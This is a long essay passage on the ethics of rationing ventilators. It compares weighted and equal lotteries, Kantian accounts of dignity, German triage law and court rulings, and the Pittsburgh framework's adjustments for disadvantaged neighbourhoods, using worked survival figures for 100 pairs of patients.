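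Wang adds tickets for prognosis and for a short stay. Doctors first exclude patients who would probably recover anyway, those too sick to benefit and those who would need the ventilator for an unreasonably long time. In Wang's example, the two remaining patients have an 80% and a 60% chance of survival. Both start with two tickets and get two more because they need the ventilator for a standard length of time. The patient at 80% gets four more for a high chance of survival, and the patient at 60% gets two more for a moderate one. They end up with eight and six tickets, so their chances of winning the ventilator are 57% and 43%, the same as if the hospital had weighted the draw in direct proportion to prognosis.

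For patients with 60% and 40% chances of survival, the odds in the draw would depend on where doctors drew the line between a moderate and a low chance. If 40% counted as low, that patient would get no tickets for prognosis and would have four tickets to the other's six. If both counted as moderate, each would have six tickets and an equal chance. Wang leaves the number of tickets to medical professionals and wants the classifications to be transparent and open to debate. Doctors can judge which patients are likely to survive, but how many tickets a better chance of survival should earn is a moral question.

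### What the 100 pairs gain and lose

The table applies these lotteries to the 100 pairs of patients at 60% and 40%.

| Rule | Ventilators for patients at 60% and 40% | Expected survivors | Chance of living, patient at 60% | Chance of living, patient at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival-maximising rule | 100 and 0 | 60 | 60% | 0% |
| Lottery weighted 60 to 40 | 60 and 40 | 52 (36 + 16) | 36% | 16% |
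| Equal-chance lottery | 50 and 50 | 50 (30 + 20) | 30% | 20% |
| Lottery that equalises the chance of living | 40 and 60 | 48 (24 + 24) | 24% | 24% |

Ten fewer patients survive under the coin toss than under the survival-maximising rule, and eight fewer survive under the weighted lottery. The weighted lottery raises the chance of survival of the patient with the worse prognosis by 16 percentage points and lowers the other patient's by 24. Under either lottery, the patient with the better prognosis loses three points for every two that the other gains. Weighting the draw saves only two more people because 40 of the ventilators still go to patients with the worse prognosis. These figures assume that the hospital knows each patient's chances. In the simulations in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, which relied on SOFA scores, a lottery reduced the number of survivors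 by fewer than two per hundred patients.

The table includes the last row because "equal chance" can mean an equal chance of treatment or an equal chance of survival. Taurek wanted to give each person an equal chance to survive, and *Saving People and Flipping Coins* (2009) traces his coin toss to a principle called "Equal Greatest Chance". In Taurek's example, the drug always works, so an equal chance of getting it is an equal chance of living. Survival on a ventilator depends on prognosis, so equalising patients' chances of living would mean giving the patient with the worse prognosis a better chance of getting the ventilator.

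Lawlor discusses an absurd version of the idea that everyone should have an equal chance. A rescuer has a 10% chance of saving Smith from drowning and a 20% chance of saving Jones, and could make the two chances equal by tying bricks to his own feet whenever he swims out to Jones. Lawlor replies that Taurek was answering a question about one particular case, not proposing a general principle of equal survival. A defender of lotteries can avoid the problem by equalising only the chance of getting the ventilator.

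### A patient at 95% and a patient at 5%

If the patients in each pair had a 95% and a 5% chance of surviving with treatment, the survival-maximising rule would save 95 people on average. A coin toss would save 50, of whom 47.5 would come from the group with the better prognosis. It would therefore save 45 fewer people, while giving each patient in the other group a 2.5% chance of living. A lottery weighted 95 to 5 would save 90.5 people, only 4.5 fewer than the survival-maximising rule, but it would do little for the patients at 5%, who would each have a one in 400 chance of living.

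Most people who would toss a coin between patients with a 51% and a 49% chance of survival will not do so when the chances are 95% and 5%. Lawlor imagines a rescuer who has a 19.9% chance of saving one person and a 20% chance of saving the other, and then one whose chances are 0.01% and 99.99%. He thinks Taurek would have to toss a coin in both cases, while someone who only wants to maximise survival would never toss one. Lawlor concludes that equal chances and successful rescues both have value, and that which matters more depends on the size of the gap. That is easier to defend than Taurek's position. In ten pairs with chances of 60% and 40%, tossing a coin saves one fewer person on average than always treating the patient with the better chance, but it gives each of the other ten patients a 20% chance of living. At 95% and 5%, it saves 4.5 fewer people and gives each of those ten a 2.5%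 chance.

Refusing to add up losses also probably does not commit anyone to a coin toss in these pairs, because there is only one person on each side. Taurek compares what each person stands to lose, and accepts that a large enough difference would decide whom he helped. Without the ventilator, one patient loses a 95% chance of living and the other a 5% chance, so a follower of Taurek could choose the first without adding anything. Rasmussen (2012), in *Should the probabilities count?*, argues that when chances of success differ, coin tosses and lotteries both lead to an "awkward conclusion". Of the methods that do not add up losses, the one she finds least problematic always picks the same option as maximising expected value. If she is right, the case for a lottery between patients with different prognoses has to rest on fairness.

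### What the loser of a draw receives

A patient who loses the lottery dies, just as they might have under the survival-maximising rule. Wang thinks such patients may be angry at their luck but cannot reasonably complain that the hospital dismissed their claims without due consideration. But a doctor who assesses a patient carefully and then chooses someone with better odds has also considered that patient's claim, so the case for a lottery has to rest on something more than due consideration.

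Before the draw, a coin toss benefits the 100 patients who have a 40% chance of survival if treated, because about 20 of them will live where otherwise all would die. After the draw, those who lost have gained nothing they can use, but a doctor can tell them or their families that the hospital did not rank them below the other patient and that they could have won. On one demanding view, the claim that they could have won must be literally true. This requires that the result could easily have gone the other way, and not only that nobody could have predicted it.

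An open draw also protects patients from favouritism. Palacios-González and colleagues make this point about sharing ventilators among hospitals, where politicians may press for their own voters to come first. They mention the perception that Florida, an important state in American presidential elections, got preferential treatment when the federal government distributed resources.

### First come, first served

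Hospitals ordinarily treat patients who need intensive care in order of arrival, but this is a poor substitute for a lottery. Pugh and colleagues, discussing regions that compete for ventilators, say that the two are equivalent only if every region has an equal chance of being first in the queue. A patient who lives far away, has no car or puts off seeking care because of the bill could not easily have been first, so the hospital cannot tell them, as it could tell the loser of a fair draw, that they had an equal chance.

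The order of arrival may also be related to prognosis. Suppose the patients with a 60% chance of survival arrived first in 70 of the 100 pairs, perhaps because they were richer and in better health. Treating whoever came first would save 54 people, 42 from their group and 12 from the other. If the patients with a 40% chance arrived first in 70 pairs, because they deteriorated sooner, the same rule would save 46. Treating patients in order of arrival saves as many people as a coin toss only when that order is unrelated to prognosis.

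*Whom Should Be Saved?* cites a recommendation to allocate scarce drugs randomly among eligible patients, not in order of arrival. *Lottery or Triage?* describes a widely cited article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that also rejected first come, first served during the pandemic, but proposed lotteries only for patients with similar prognoses. Under that proposal, a patient with a 40% chance of survival would enter a lottery with a patient at 60% only if the hospital judged their prognoses similar.

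The queue has one practical advantage over a lottery, which is that it works when patients arrive one at a time. A lottery needs several candidates at once. If a ventilator is free and only one person needs it, a hospital that waited to hold a fair draw might let that person die while the ventilator went unused. It could instead treat patients as they arrive while ventilators last, then hold a draw among everyone waiting each time one becomes free. The first patients of the day would still get ventilators because they arrived early, unless the hospital was willing to take a ventilator away from someone already using it.

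## The case for dignity and non-discrimination as limits

A hospital can try to treat patients as equals without a lottery by keeping certain facts out of the ranking, such as how useful patients are to society or whether they have a disability. People who defend these limits appeal to human dignity, laws against discrimination, or both. The two appeals support different rules, and one version of the appeal to dignity supports a lottery after all.

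### A worth that admits no equivalent

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that persons have dignity, a worth above all price. Something has a price if an equivalent could replace it, but nothing can make up for the loss of a person. Kant also wrote that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means.

Kerstein (2024), in *Kantian Dignity and the Allocation of Scarce, Life-Saving Resources*, works out what these ideas would mean for ventilators and intensive care beds. On the reading he calls Orthodox Kantianism, a person's worth is unconditional, so it does not depend on health, happiness, intelligence, achievements or even good behaviour. It is also incomparable. No amount of money equals it, and no group of people has more of it than another group, however large. The argument for a limit on triage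 then runs as follows:

1. All persons have unconditional and incomparable worth.
2. It is wrong to treat one person as having more worth than another.
3. A hospital that gives one patient the ventilator outright, because that patient would live longer or has had fewer years so far, treats that patient as having more worth.
4. So the hospital must not choose on those grounds, and should presumably give both patients an equal chance.

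Premise 3 is the one to dispute. A lifeguard who swims to the nearer of two drowning people is judging which rescue is more likely to succeed, not whose life is worth more. Doctors could say the same when they choose a patient with a 60% chance of survival over one with a 40% chance. Kerstein's cases do not settle this, because they concern how long patients would live, not their chances of surviving treatment. An orthodox Kantian could perhaps accept the lifeguard's reason for a single pair of patients, since it does not involve adding people up. But defenders of the survival-maximising rule also point out that it saves 60 people in the 100 pairs, while a coin toss saves 50. On the orthodox view that difference does not matter, because 60 people have no more worth than 50.

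### Where the Kantian accounts lead

Kerstein rejects the orthodox account because of its implications in particular cases. Suppose a 13-year-old would live for many decades with treatment and a 60-year-old would live for only a few years. The account requires doctors to give them equal chances of treatment, though many people think doctors may choose the child. Doctors cannot justify that choice by saying that the older patient has already had a full life, because unconditional worth does not decrease with age. The implications are even harder to accept when the numbers are large. If worth is incomparable, a rescuer who saves 50,000 people instead of five, on the grounds that many people have more worth than a few, violates human dignity.

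Kerstein's revised account instead gives persons "preeminent" worth. No quantity of anything else can equal the value of one person, but twenty people may have more worth than one. He adds that one way to respect something of special value is to keep it in existence longer. Australia's government has a recovery plan to do this for the Wollemi pine, a tree from the time of the dinosaurs. Similarly, a hospital may give the treatment to the 13-year-old, who will live longer as a person. It may also hold a lottery, because someone who treats people's worth as incomparable still treats it as greater than the worth of anything else.

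The revised account does exclude some reasons for choosing one patient over another. Kerstein asks us to imagine that every living species has this kind of worth and that we can save only one of two plants. Choosing one solely because it yields a blue pigment would not honour the worth of both, since the pigment is valuable only if somebody wants it. A patient's looks, talents and money are also valuable only on that condition. If two patients would otherwise have equal chances, the hospital should not give one priority for being rich.

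The table gives the verdicts of both accounts on Kerstein's four main cases. "Wrong in itself" means wrong unless something more important outweighs it.

| Patients who need the same treatment | Orthodox account | Revised account |
|---|---|---|
| A 13-year-old with decades to live, a 60-year-old with a few years | Equal chances | Treat the 13-year-old, or give equal chances |
| Edward, 70, with ten years to live if he survives hospital; Fran, 70, with less than one | Equal chances | Treat Edward, or give equal chances |
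| Abby, 7, who could live 80 more years; Bethany, 7, from a deprived area, who could live 60 | Equal chances | Treat Abby, or give equal chances; treating Bethany outright is wrong in itself |
| Danny, 60, with 20 years to live; Cindy, 60, with ten, partly because of what Danny did | Equal chances | Treat Danny, or give equal chances; treating Cindy outright is wrong in itself |

The last case is the most awkward for the revised account. Danny, a land speculator, deliberately kept health clinics out of Cindy's neighbourhood to protect a scheme, which delayed treatment for her diabetes. On this account, the wrong changes neither person's worth, so the hospital may treat Danny outright because he would live longer. Kerstein accepts that some readers will hold this against his account. He replies that the account covers only part of what dignity requires, and that treating Cindy might still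 be right all things considered.

Kerstein defines persons by capacities such as setting goals and acting on moral rules, and he says that people with severe dementia probably fall below the threshold. On his account, a hospital that saved five such patients instead of one patient who meets the threshold would probably fail to respect dignity. Anyone who appeals to dignity to protect disabled patients therefore needs a basis for it that includes every human being, whatever their mental condition. German constitutional law understands dignity this way.

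### Three different limits

People who object that a triage program violates dignity may want it to stop ranking patients by the worth of their lives, ignore protected traits such as disability and age, or ignore survival chances altogether. The table applies each limit to the 100 pairs of patients with survival chances of 60% and 40%.

| Limit | What the program may not use | Expected survivors |
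|---|---|---|
| No ranking by the worth of a life | Social usefulness, wealth, judgements about quality of life | 60 |
| No use of protected traits | Disability or age, including as a shortcut to prognosis | 60 if other evidence shows who has the better chance; 50 if the trait is the only evidence |
| No use of survival chances | Any comparison of prognoses | 50, if a coin toss replaces the ranking |

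Both of Kerstein's accounts include the unconditional worth of persons, which is enough to justify the ban on ranking lives by their worth. Hardly any defenders of the survival-maximising rule would object, because that rule does not consider a patient's wealth or usefulness. The disagreement is over whether to count life-years. An orthodox Kantian thinks that preferring the patient with more years ahead treats one person as worth more, while Kerstein thinks it can respect the worth of persons.

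Dignity gives less support to a ban on using protected traits. Under Kerstein's revised account, a hospital may choose a 13-year-old over a 60-year-old if the reason is that the 13-year-old has more years of life ahead. The history of discrimination is a better argument for the ban. Doctors may assume that a disability worsens a patient's prognosis when it doesn't, and a program trained on their past decisions could reproduce the assumption. The case for the ban is also stronger for disability than for age. A rule that favours the young can treat people alike over their whole lives, because everyone who grows old was once young, but a rule that favours non-disabled people never benefits someone born with a disability. The German constitution's list of protected traits includes disability but not age.

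Someone can reject every ranking of lives by their worth and still think that a hospital should give its ventilators to the patients for whom they are most likely to work. Forbidding the use of survival chances therefore requires a stronger premise, such as that each life has incomparable worth, or that two patients who will both die without a ventilator have equal claims to it.

### Weighing lives in German law

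Germany has tested these limits in court more fully than other countries. Its constitution, the Basic Law, begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. The Aviation Security Act of 2005 allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked passenger aircraft if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. The Federal Constitutional Court struck this power down on 15 February 2006. It held that the state would be treating innocent passengers and crew as mere objects in an operation to save others. The court also rejected the argument that those on board would soon die anyway, holding that human life has the same protection however little of it remains.

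The objection to treating people as objects is hard to apply to triage between new arrivals. The air force would kill the passengers, whereas a patient who never gets a ventilator dies of an illness. Kerstein also argues that refusing someone a scarce resource in cases like those he discusses does not use that person as a means. Taking a ventilator away from a patient already on it is closer to the aircraft case. The court's remark about remaining life applies to triage more directly, because it counts against any public rule that gives patients lower priority for having fewer years left.

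When COVID-19 arrived, Germany had no statute on triage, only recommendations from medical societies. People with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that they had too little protection, and the court agreed in an order of 16 December 2021. Relying on the Basic Law's ban on disadvantaging anyone because of disability, it required the legislature to act without delay. The court also said that the ban on weighing one life against another does not by itself prevent a legislature from setting criteria for scarce treatment, so long as the criteria respect the constitution.

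The *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)* (April 2026), from the council that represents Germany's disability organisations, explains which criteria the court had in mind. Doctors may consider a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, meaning the chance of surviving the acute illness with intensive care. Other illnesses may count only if they directly affect that chance. The judges saw a danger that doctors would automatically associate a disability with other illnesses or with poor prospects of recovery.

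### Section 5c

Parliament responded in December 2022 by adding section 5c to the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany*, a legal summary from December 2025, sets out its terms. The section applied to shortages of life-sustaining intensive care that a communicable disease had at least partly caused. Doctors could allocate treatment only according to current and short-term survival probability, and the text expressly barred them from considering disability, age or frailty. They also could not reallocate treatment already assigned to a patient. In general, two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree on the decision. Hospitals had to document and report how they carried out triage.

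The section was almost precise enough to serve as a specification for a triage AI. It ruled out considering life expectancy after discharge and giving health workers extra priority. Read literally, it also ruled out considering expected length of stay, which Pugh and colleagues include in their formula. A lottery between patients with different prognoses would also have been hard to reconcile with the text, since it would allocate the ventilator at random rather than by likelihood of survival.

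In the 100 pairs, a program that followed section 5c could have given every ventilator to the patient with the 60% chance and saved 60 people on average, as many as the survival-maximising rule. Germany's statute let doctors compare survival chances and banned other reasons for choosing, so it had little in common with the orthodox Kantian position. It would have led to more deaths than the survival-maximising rule mainly where patients needed ventilators for very different lengths of time, or where a patient with a much better prognosis arrived when all the ventilators were in use.

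### A void statute and sixteen legislatures

The Constitutional Court declared section 5c void on 23 September 2025, less than three years after it took effect, and published the order on 4 November. Fourteen doctors had challenged the section with the support of the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union. According to the Library of Congress, they claimed that it violated their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practise their occupation. The conscience claim failed because they had described their work in general, not particular treatment decisions. The occupation claim succeeded because the section restricted how doctors treat patients and the federation had no power to pass it. The federation may legislate to control infections, but the section dealt with the consequences of a pandemic, not with fighting the disease. Two of the eight judges dissented.

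In its 2025 order, the court found that the federation had exceeded its powers, but did not say whether the criteria in section 5c were acceptable. In 2006 it had also found that the federation had exceeded its powers, but went on to rule that shooting down the aircraft would violate dignity. The 2025 order is therefore not evidence that short-term survival is the wrong criterion, or that a ban on reallocation is unconstitutional.

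Groups reacted to the decision in line with their interests. The Ärztekammer Bremen, the city's medical chamber, welcomed it in a press release, *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). The Deutscher Behindertenrat called it a disastrous signal in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025) and warned that disabled people's protection might depend on where they live. Germany's federal and state disability commissioners pointed out in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) that the duty from the 2021 order still stood and that the Länder, the sixteen federal states, now had to meet it.

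The Länder have moved slowly. In a written question in Berlin's parliament, *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, Wahlen (2025) asked what the city's government planned to do. The government replied in December 2025 that the power to legislate lay with the Länder and that all sixteen needed the same rules, but it gave no timetable. At their conference in Hanover in June 2026, the state health ministers agreed, with no votes against, that Germany needs a statute that protects disabled people from discrimination and gives doctors legal certainty (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026). They decided to commission a legal opinion on whether the Länder can pass such a statute that is compatible with basic rights and the court's case law, or whether it has to be a federal law. The opinion is also supposed to suggest a wording.

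The 2025 order mentioned that the federal parliament could instead regulate doctor-patient contracts through the General Act on Equal Treatment, although parliament had expressly declined to do so when it passed section 5c. A developer who wanted to build a triage AI for German hospitals in mid-2026 would have had to consider a constitutional duty that no statute spelled out.

### Whether short-term survival discriminates

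Many disabled people think that even the criterion in section 5c puts them at a disadvantage. The commissioners' plain-language statement, *Wir brauchen Regeln für den Schutz von Menschen mit Behinderung* (2025), says that if help goes first to whoever is most likely to survive, disabled people may get none. This can happen because doctors underestimate their chances, but also when the estimates are right. Some disabilities weaken the lungs or heart, and if a hospital always puts patients with a better prognosis first, people with those disabilities will come after almost everyone else.

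The Deutscher Behindertenrat accepts short-term survival probability as the sole criterion, but would have doctors use it only to decide whether each patient has a concrete prospect of surviving with intensive care. If several patients do, it would forbid doctors from comparing their prospects, because it thinks discrimination is especially likely at that point. It does not say in its paper how doctors should then choose. A lottery or treating patients in order of arrival would fit the proposal.

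One reply is that comparing prognoses does not single out disability. A deaf patient or a wheelchair user with healthy lungs has the same chance of surviving as anyone else with the same infection, and gets the same priority. A patient whose disability reduces their chance gets the same priority as any other patient with that chance. Lawyers would still ask whether this is indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. The justification is that more people live, and survival of the acute illness is a permissible criterion under the 2021 order.

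The comparison also saves some disabled people. Suppose 30 of the 200 patients in the 100 pairs are disabled, 10 with a 60% chance of survival and 20 with a 40% chance.

| Rule | Disabled survivors, of 30 | Other survivors, of 170 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the better prognosis | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Toss a coin | 7 | 43 | 50 |

The objection is correct about these patients. Under the survival-maximising rule, 20% of the disabled patients and about 32% of the others survive, and the coin toss nearly closes that gap. But the coin toss saves only one more disabled patient, while eleven more of the others die. With these odds, it helps disabled patients as a group only if more than 60% of them have the worse prognosis in their pair. If only half did, fewer disabled patients would survive under the coin toss than under the survival-maximising rule.

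How many more lives would be lost under the council's proposal depends on what counts as a concrete prospect. If a hospital counted a 5% chance of survival and tossed a coin between patients at 95% and 5%, it would save on average 45 fewer people per 100 pairs than if it always treated the patient with the better chance. If the threshold were 10%, as in the procedure Savulescu and colleagues proposed, the patient at 5% would not qualify and the hospital would lose no additional lives. But a patient at 9% would get no chance of treatment while one at 11% drew lots with a patient at 95%, and people whose disabilities affect their lungs would often be just below the threshold.

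The council makes a stronger case about stereotypes. It asks for written reasons, for several people to take part in each decision, including nurses and doctors who are not treating the patient, and for a trained advocate in each hospital to represent disabled patients. Software needs equivalent checks. The SOFA score's test of consciousness depends partly on how well a patient speaks and moves. Somebody with cerebral palsy who could not speak before falling ill may lose points on that test for a reason unrelated to their chance of survival, and so look sicker than they are. A program could instead score the change from the patient's usual condition. That would remove the error while still allowing the program to compare prognoses, so it would answer the complaint about stereotypes without causing more deaths.

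### Whether dignity is too vague

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept in a 2003 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. She argued that people who appeal to it are either restating another principle, such as respect for persons and their autonomy, or using a slogan that adds nothing. Kerstein's two accounts of respect for dignity give her some support, because they conflict about triage. The orthodox account requires a lottery between Edward and Fran, while the revised one lets doctors treat Edward outright. If a hospital's policy said only "respect the dignity of patients", its developers would not know whether to count survivors, count life-years or hold a lottery.

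German law also partly supports her view. The 2021 order relied on the ban on disability discrimination, which can be stated and applied without mentioning dignity. The same is true of most of section 5c.

But a limit can be useful without picking a patient. It can rule out certain reasons precisely and leave the choice to another rule. Section 5c named the one factor doctors could use and several they could not, and a programmer could check a list of inputs against it. Maximising benefit is no clearer than such a limit until somebody decides whether benefit means lives or life-years.

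Dignity is also hard to replace in cases that a ban on discrimination doesn't cover. Such a ban protects the groups it lists, which usually don't include the poor or the unpopular. A hospital that ranked patients by how much the public admired them might break no rule about disability, age or race. The objection would be that nobody's claim to be rescued depends on being admired, which follows from Kant's view that a person's worth is unconditional. Whether that worth is also incomparable is a separate question, and ten lives in the 100 pairs depend on the answer.

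## The case for combining survival with social justice

Some doctors and ethicists would rank patients partly by whether they come from a disadvantaged community, whereas a ban on discrimination keeps certain facts about patients out of the ranking. Ranking patients by their chance of survival tends to place poor people lower, because they have more chronic illness. Proponents still want triage to save many lives, but they would accept somewhat fewer survivors to avoid deepening that disadvantage.

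### A correction to the survival score

During the pandemic, Douglas White, an intensive care doctor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleague Bernard Lo proposed a way to combine survival with social justice. In *Mitigating Inequities and Saving Lives with ICU Triage during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), they consider both pure maximising and random allocation seriously flawed. Maximising may compound the harm that COVID-19 had already done to poor, Black, Latino and Indigenous communities, and random allocation may not help them either. *Twice as many Black COVID patients deemed lowest priority in ICU triage*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, describes a simulation in which a lottery led to more deaths without improving racial equity.

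White and Lo, quoted in RealClearInvestigations (2021), think a society that creates disparities through unfair policies has a "special obligation" to reduce them, even if doing so saves "somewhat fewer overall lives".

Under their mechanism, doctors score patients mainly on prognosis, then improve the score of anyone from a highly disadvantaged neighbourhood by a fixed amount, the "correction factor". A poor patient can then get the same score as a richer one with a somewhat better prognosis, but a patient who will almost certainly die still ranks below patients who will probably live.

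### The Pittsburgh framework

The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) turns this idea into a full procedure, for use only when intensive care is overwhelmed and transfers to other hospitals have failed. A triage team, separate from the doctors treating the patients, scores each patient, and those with the lowest scores get priority.

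| What the team considers | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying in hospital: under 25%, 25–49%, 50–75%, over 75% | +1, +2, +3 or +4 |
| Death expected within a year from an end-stage condition, even if the patient survives the acute illness | +4 |
| Frontline essential worker in a high-risk job | −1 |
| Home in a highly disadvantaged neighbourhood | −1 |
| Same score, significant age difference | Younger patient first |
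| Same score, similar ages | Random draw |

Essential workers, including bus drivers and grocery clerks as well as nurses, get a point because they took on extra risk for everyone else. The neighbourhood point depends on the Area Deprivation Index, which combines 17 measures of conditions such as income, education, employment and housing for areas of about 1,500 people. Staff can look up a patient's home address on the index in under a minute, and patients in the three most deprived tenths of the scale qualify. The framework does not use race directly because of legal and political barriers. Younger patients win ties because they have had the least chance to live through life's stages.

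The team ignores quality of life and long-term life expectancy, so a patient who could live three more years ranks equally with one who could live thirty. But it gives great weight to death within a year. A patient with a 90% chance of leaving hospital alive and an end-stage condition scores 5, while a patient with a 20% chance and no such condition scores 4 and goes first. The framework classes this criterion as a measure of efficiency, but in 100 such pairs it would save 20 people instead of 90, if everyone who leaves hospital alive counts as saved.

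The neighbourhood point has a smaller effect. In each of the 100 pairs, the patient with a 60% chance of survival scores 2 and the patient with a 40% chance scores 3. If only the patient with the 40% chance lives in a disadvantaged area, both score 2, and they draw lots if they are of similar age. Suppose 20 of the patients with a 60% chance and 40 of those with a 40% chance live in such areas, and that where one patient in a pair lives is independent of where the other lives.

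| Rule | Survivors among 60 disadvantaged patients | Survivors among 140 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the better prognosis | 12.0 (20%) | 48.0 (34%) | 60.0 |
| Take one point off for neighbourhood | 18.4 (31%) | 38.4 (27%) | 56.8 |
| Toss a coin for everyone | 14.0 (23%) | 36.0 (26%) | 50.0 |

With these figures, the correction saves more disadvantaged patients than a coin toss and causes about three extra deaths instead of ten. This is a good argument for White and Lo's approach over a plain lottery. However, the correction overshoots, because disadvantaged patients end up with the higher survival rate.

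The neighbourhood adjustment may have only a modest effect among real patients. Ross-Driscoll and colleagues, in *To the Editor* (2021), scored intensive care patients under several frameworks. At one cut-off, the adjustment moved 49 Black and 16 white patients into the higher priority group, while dropping a criterion that penalised patients likely to die within five years moved 236 Black and 197 white patients. A hospital that wants to help patients with chronic illness may achieve more by ignoring long-term survival, as the Pittsburgh framework already does, than by adjusting scores for neighbourhood.

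### Pennsylvania's weighted lotteries

White and his colleagues also tried to combine the two aims in a lottery that improves disadvantaged patients' odds instead of their rank. In slides titled *Mitigating Inequities with a Weighted Lottery to Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Medications*, White argues that removing barriers to care only stops inequities from growing, and that reducing them takes additional resources for the groups the pandemic hit hardest.

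The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) used weighted lotteries to allocate the antiviral drug remdesivir, at 23 hospitals according to RT Magazine. Slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2024) show that the May 2020 weights raised the chances of essential workers and people from the most deprived areas by 25%, and cut the chances of patients likely to die within a year from an underlying condition by 50%.

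*Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes a later draw. In December 2021, UPMC learned that it would receive 450 courses of an antibody treatment that helped protect people with weak immune systems from COVID-19. It had more than 200,000 potentially eligible patients. A committee rejected first come, first served and referral by doctors because both would probably have widened disparities. It limited the first draw to the 10,834 patients with the most severely weakened immune systems. The 1,800 of them from disadvantaged neighbourhoods got two entries each, and the rest got one. This gave patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods about a 7% chance of being drawn, compared with 3.6% for the others. In an unweighted draw, everyone would have had a chance of about 4.2%.

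People from disadvantaged neighbourhoods won 131 of the 450 courses, or 29.1%, compared with an average of 16.6% in simulated draws without weights. Black patients won 41 courses instead of about 32. But only 125 winners received the drug. Many declined it, staff could not reach others by telephone, and some were no longer eligible. Three of the 41 Black winners received it, compared with 118 of the 402 white winners. Black patients made up 7.1% of the people in the draw, 9.1% of the winners and 2.4% of those treated.

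The weighting worked as intended for deprived neighbourhoods, whose winners accepted the drug at almost the same rate as winners from other areas. For Black patients, difficulties after the draw more than cancelled the gain. The lottery is also an easier case than allocating ventilators. Supplies arrived about every two weeks and UPMC eventually offered the drug to everyone in the group, so the first draw mostly decided who waited. McCreary and colleagues do not report how many infections or deaths the weighting prevented or caused.

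### When justice should come first

Some ethicists defend prioritising survival by citing a consensus that medical outcomes come first in emergencies. Reid (2020), in *Maximizing outcomes in triage of critical care resources*, disputes that this consensus ever existed. She also argues that once countries were preparing for further waves of COVID-19, a shortage of intensive care was no longer an unanticipated emergency, so planners had time to balance several values.

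Reid would still put a patient with a 90% chance of survival ahead of one with a 10% chance. When the chances are closer, she thinks the difference may not justify treating one patient and refusing the other. Holzer, Biller-Andorno and Baumann (2024) point out in *The role of social justice in triage revisited* that many guidelines mention both justice and efficiency, which supports Reid, but that most make saving lives the primary aim. Reid is therefore more convincing about what planners should do than about what they had agreed on.

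Holzer and colleagues doubt that anyone can reconcile the two aims, and argue that a hospital that claims to balance them is trading one against the other. Suppose a hospital promises to maximise survival without ever worsening existing inequality. If disadvantage lowers people's chances of survival, the hospital breaks that promise whenever it ranks patients by survival. Treating close prognoses as equal, as Reid suggests, reduces the harm but leaves disadvantaged patients with worse odds overall. A large correction factor can remove the gap, but more people then die.

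Holzer and colleagues propose using a threshold to decide between survival and justice. In moral philosophy, a threshold deontologist thinks some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, but become permissible once the good is large enough. Similarly, Holzer and colleagues would accept additional deaths for the sake of justice only if the injustice to be reduced is grave enough. Survival comes first in a moderately unjust society, or in an acute emergency with high mortality. Justice may come first in a deeply unjust society, or in a shortage that continues long after the acute phase. The importance of each aim changes by degrees, so they do not expect a sudden switch between the two.

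Vogelstein and Krishnamurthi, two critics whom Holzer and colleagues discuss, would refuse the trade even if it meant 1,001 deaths instead of 1,000. They deny that a hospital may sacrifice innocent patients to remedy an injustice that it did not primarily cause. Holzer and colleagues reply that this position treats one additional death as worse than any amount of injustice, although injustice also shortens lives and damages public trust, and its effects accumulate. This is a good reply to an absolute refusal. To justify a particular policy, though, they would also have to show that changing the triage rule reduces the wider injustice, and they acknowledge that this needs empirical study.

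The threshold is hard to apply in the cases that matter most. In the spring of 2020, the United States faced an acute emergency and had severe health disparities, so one part of the theory favoured survival and the other justice. Holzer and colleagues do not say where the threshold lies or which triage criteria should follow from it, so a programmer would have to decide both to implement their account.

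### The Council of Europe's two aims

In February 2023, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted a recommendation on access to scarce medicines and medical equipment. It applies to all 46 member states, according to the Council's *Equitable access to medicinal products and medical equipment*. Van Assche's (2022) *Explanatory memorandum to the draft Recommendation on Equitable access to medicinal products* explains the main articles. Article 4 forbids discrimination and bars hospitals from excluding anyone in advance. Article 5 requires specific attention to people whose health suffers from poverty, disability, chronic disease or age, so that priority rules do not reinforce existing inequities. Under Article 6, states should minimise deaths first and illness second, which can mean ranking patients by their short-term chance of survival.

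Articles 5 and 6 conflict when disadvantage lowers someone's chance of surviving, for example through kidney disease. The memorandum's one way to satisfy both is to consider difficult living conditions when judging what would happen to a patient without the treatment. This fits the survival-maximising rule, because a patient in crowded housing may do worse without a drug and so gain more from getting it. It does not help with ventilators if every patient refused a ventilator will die, since living conditions then make no difference to the outcome without treatment. The memorandum also allows "positive measures" in favour of disadvantaged people, but does not specify how many deaths a state may accept for them.

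### What one point is worth

Any rule that combines two aims needs a weight for each, and critics can fairly ask how the weights were chosen. In 2020, UPMC raised the chances of people from deprived areas by 25%. In 2021, for the same purpose, it gave people from such areas a second lottery entry, which roughly doubled their chances relative to everyone else.

The number of lives lost by taking one point off a patient's score in the Pittsburgh framework also varies. Patients with a 51% and a 50% chance of survival fall on either side of a scoring boundary, so taking a point off the second patient's score leads to a random draw, which saves half a life fewer per 100 pairs than always choosing the first. Patients with a 75% and a 25% chance are also only one point apart, but a draw between them would save 50 people per 100 pairs instead of 75.

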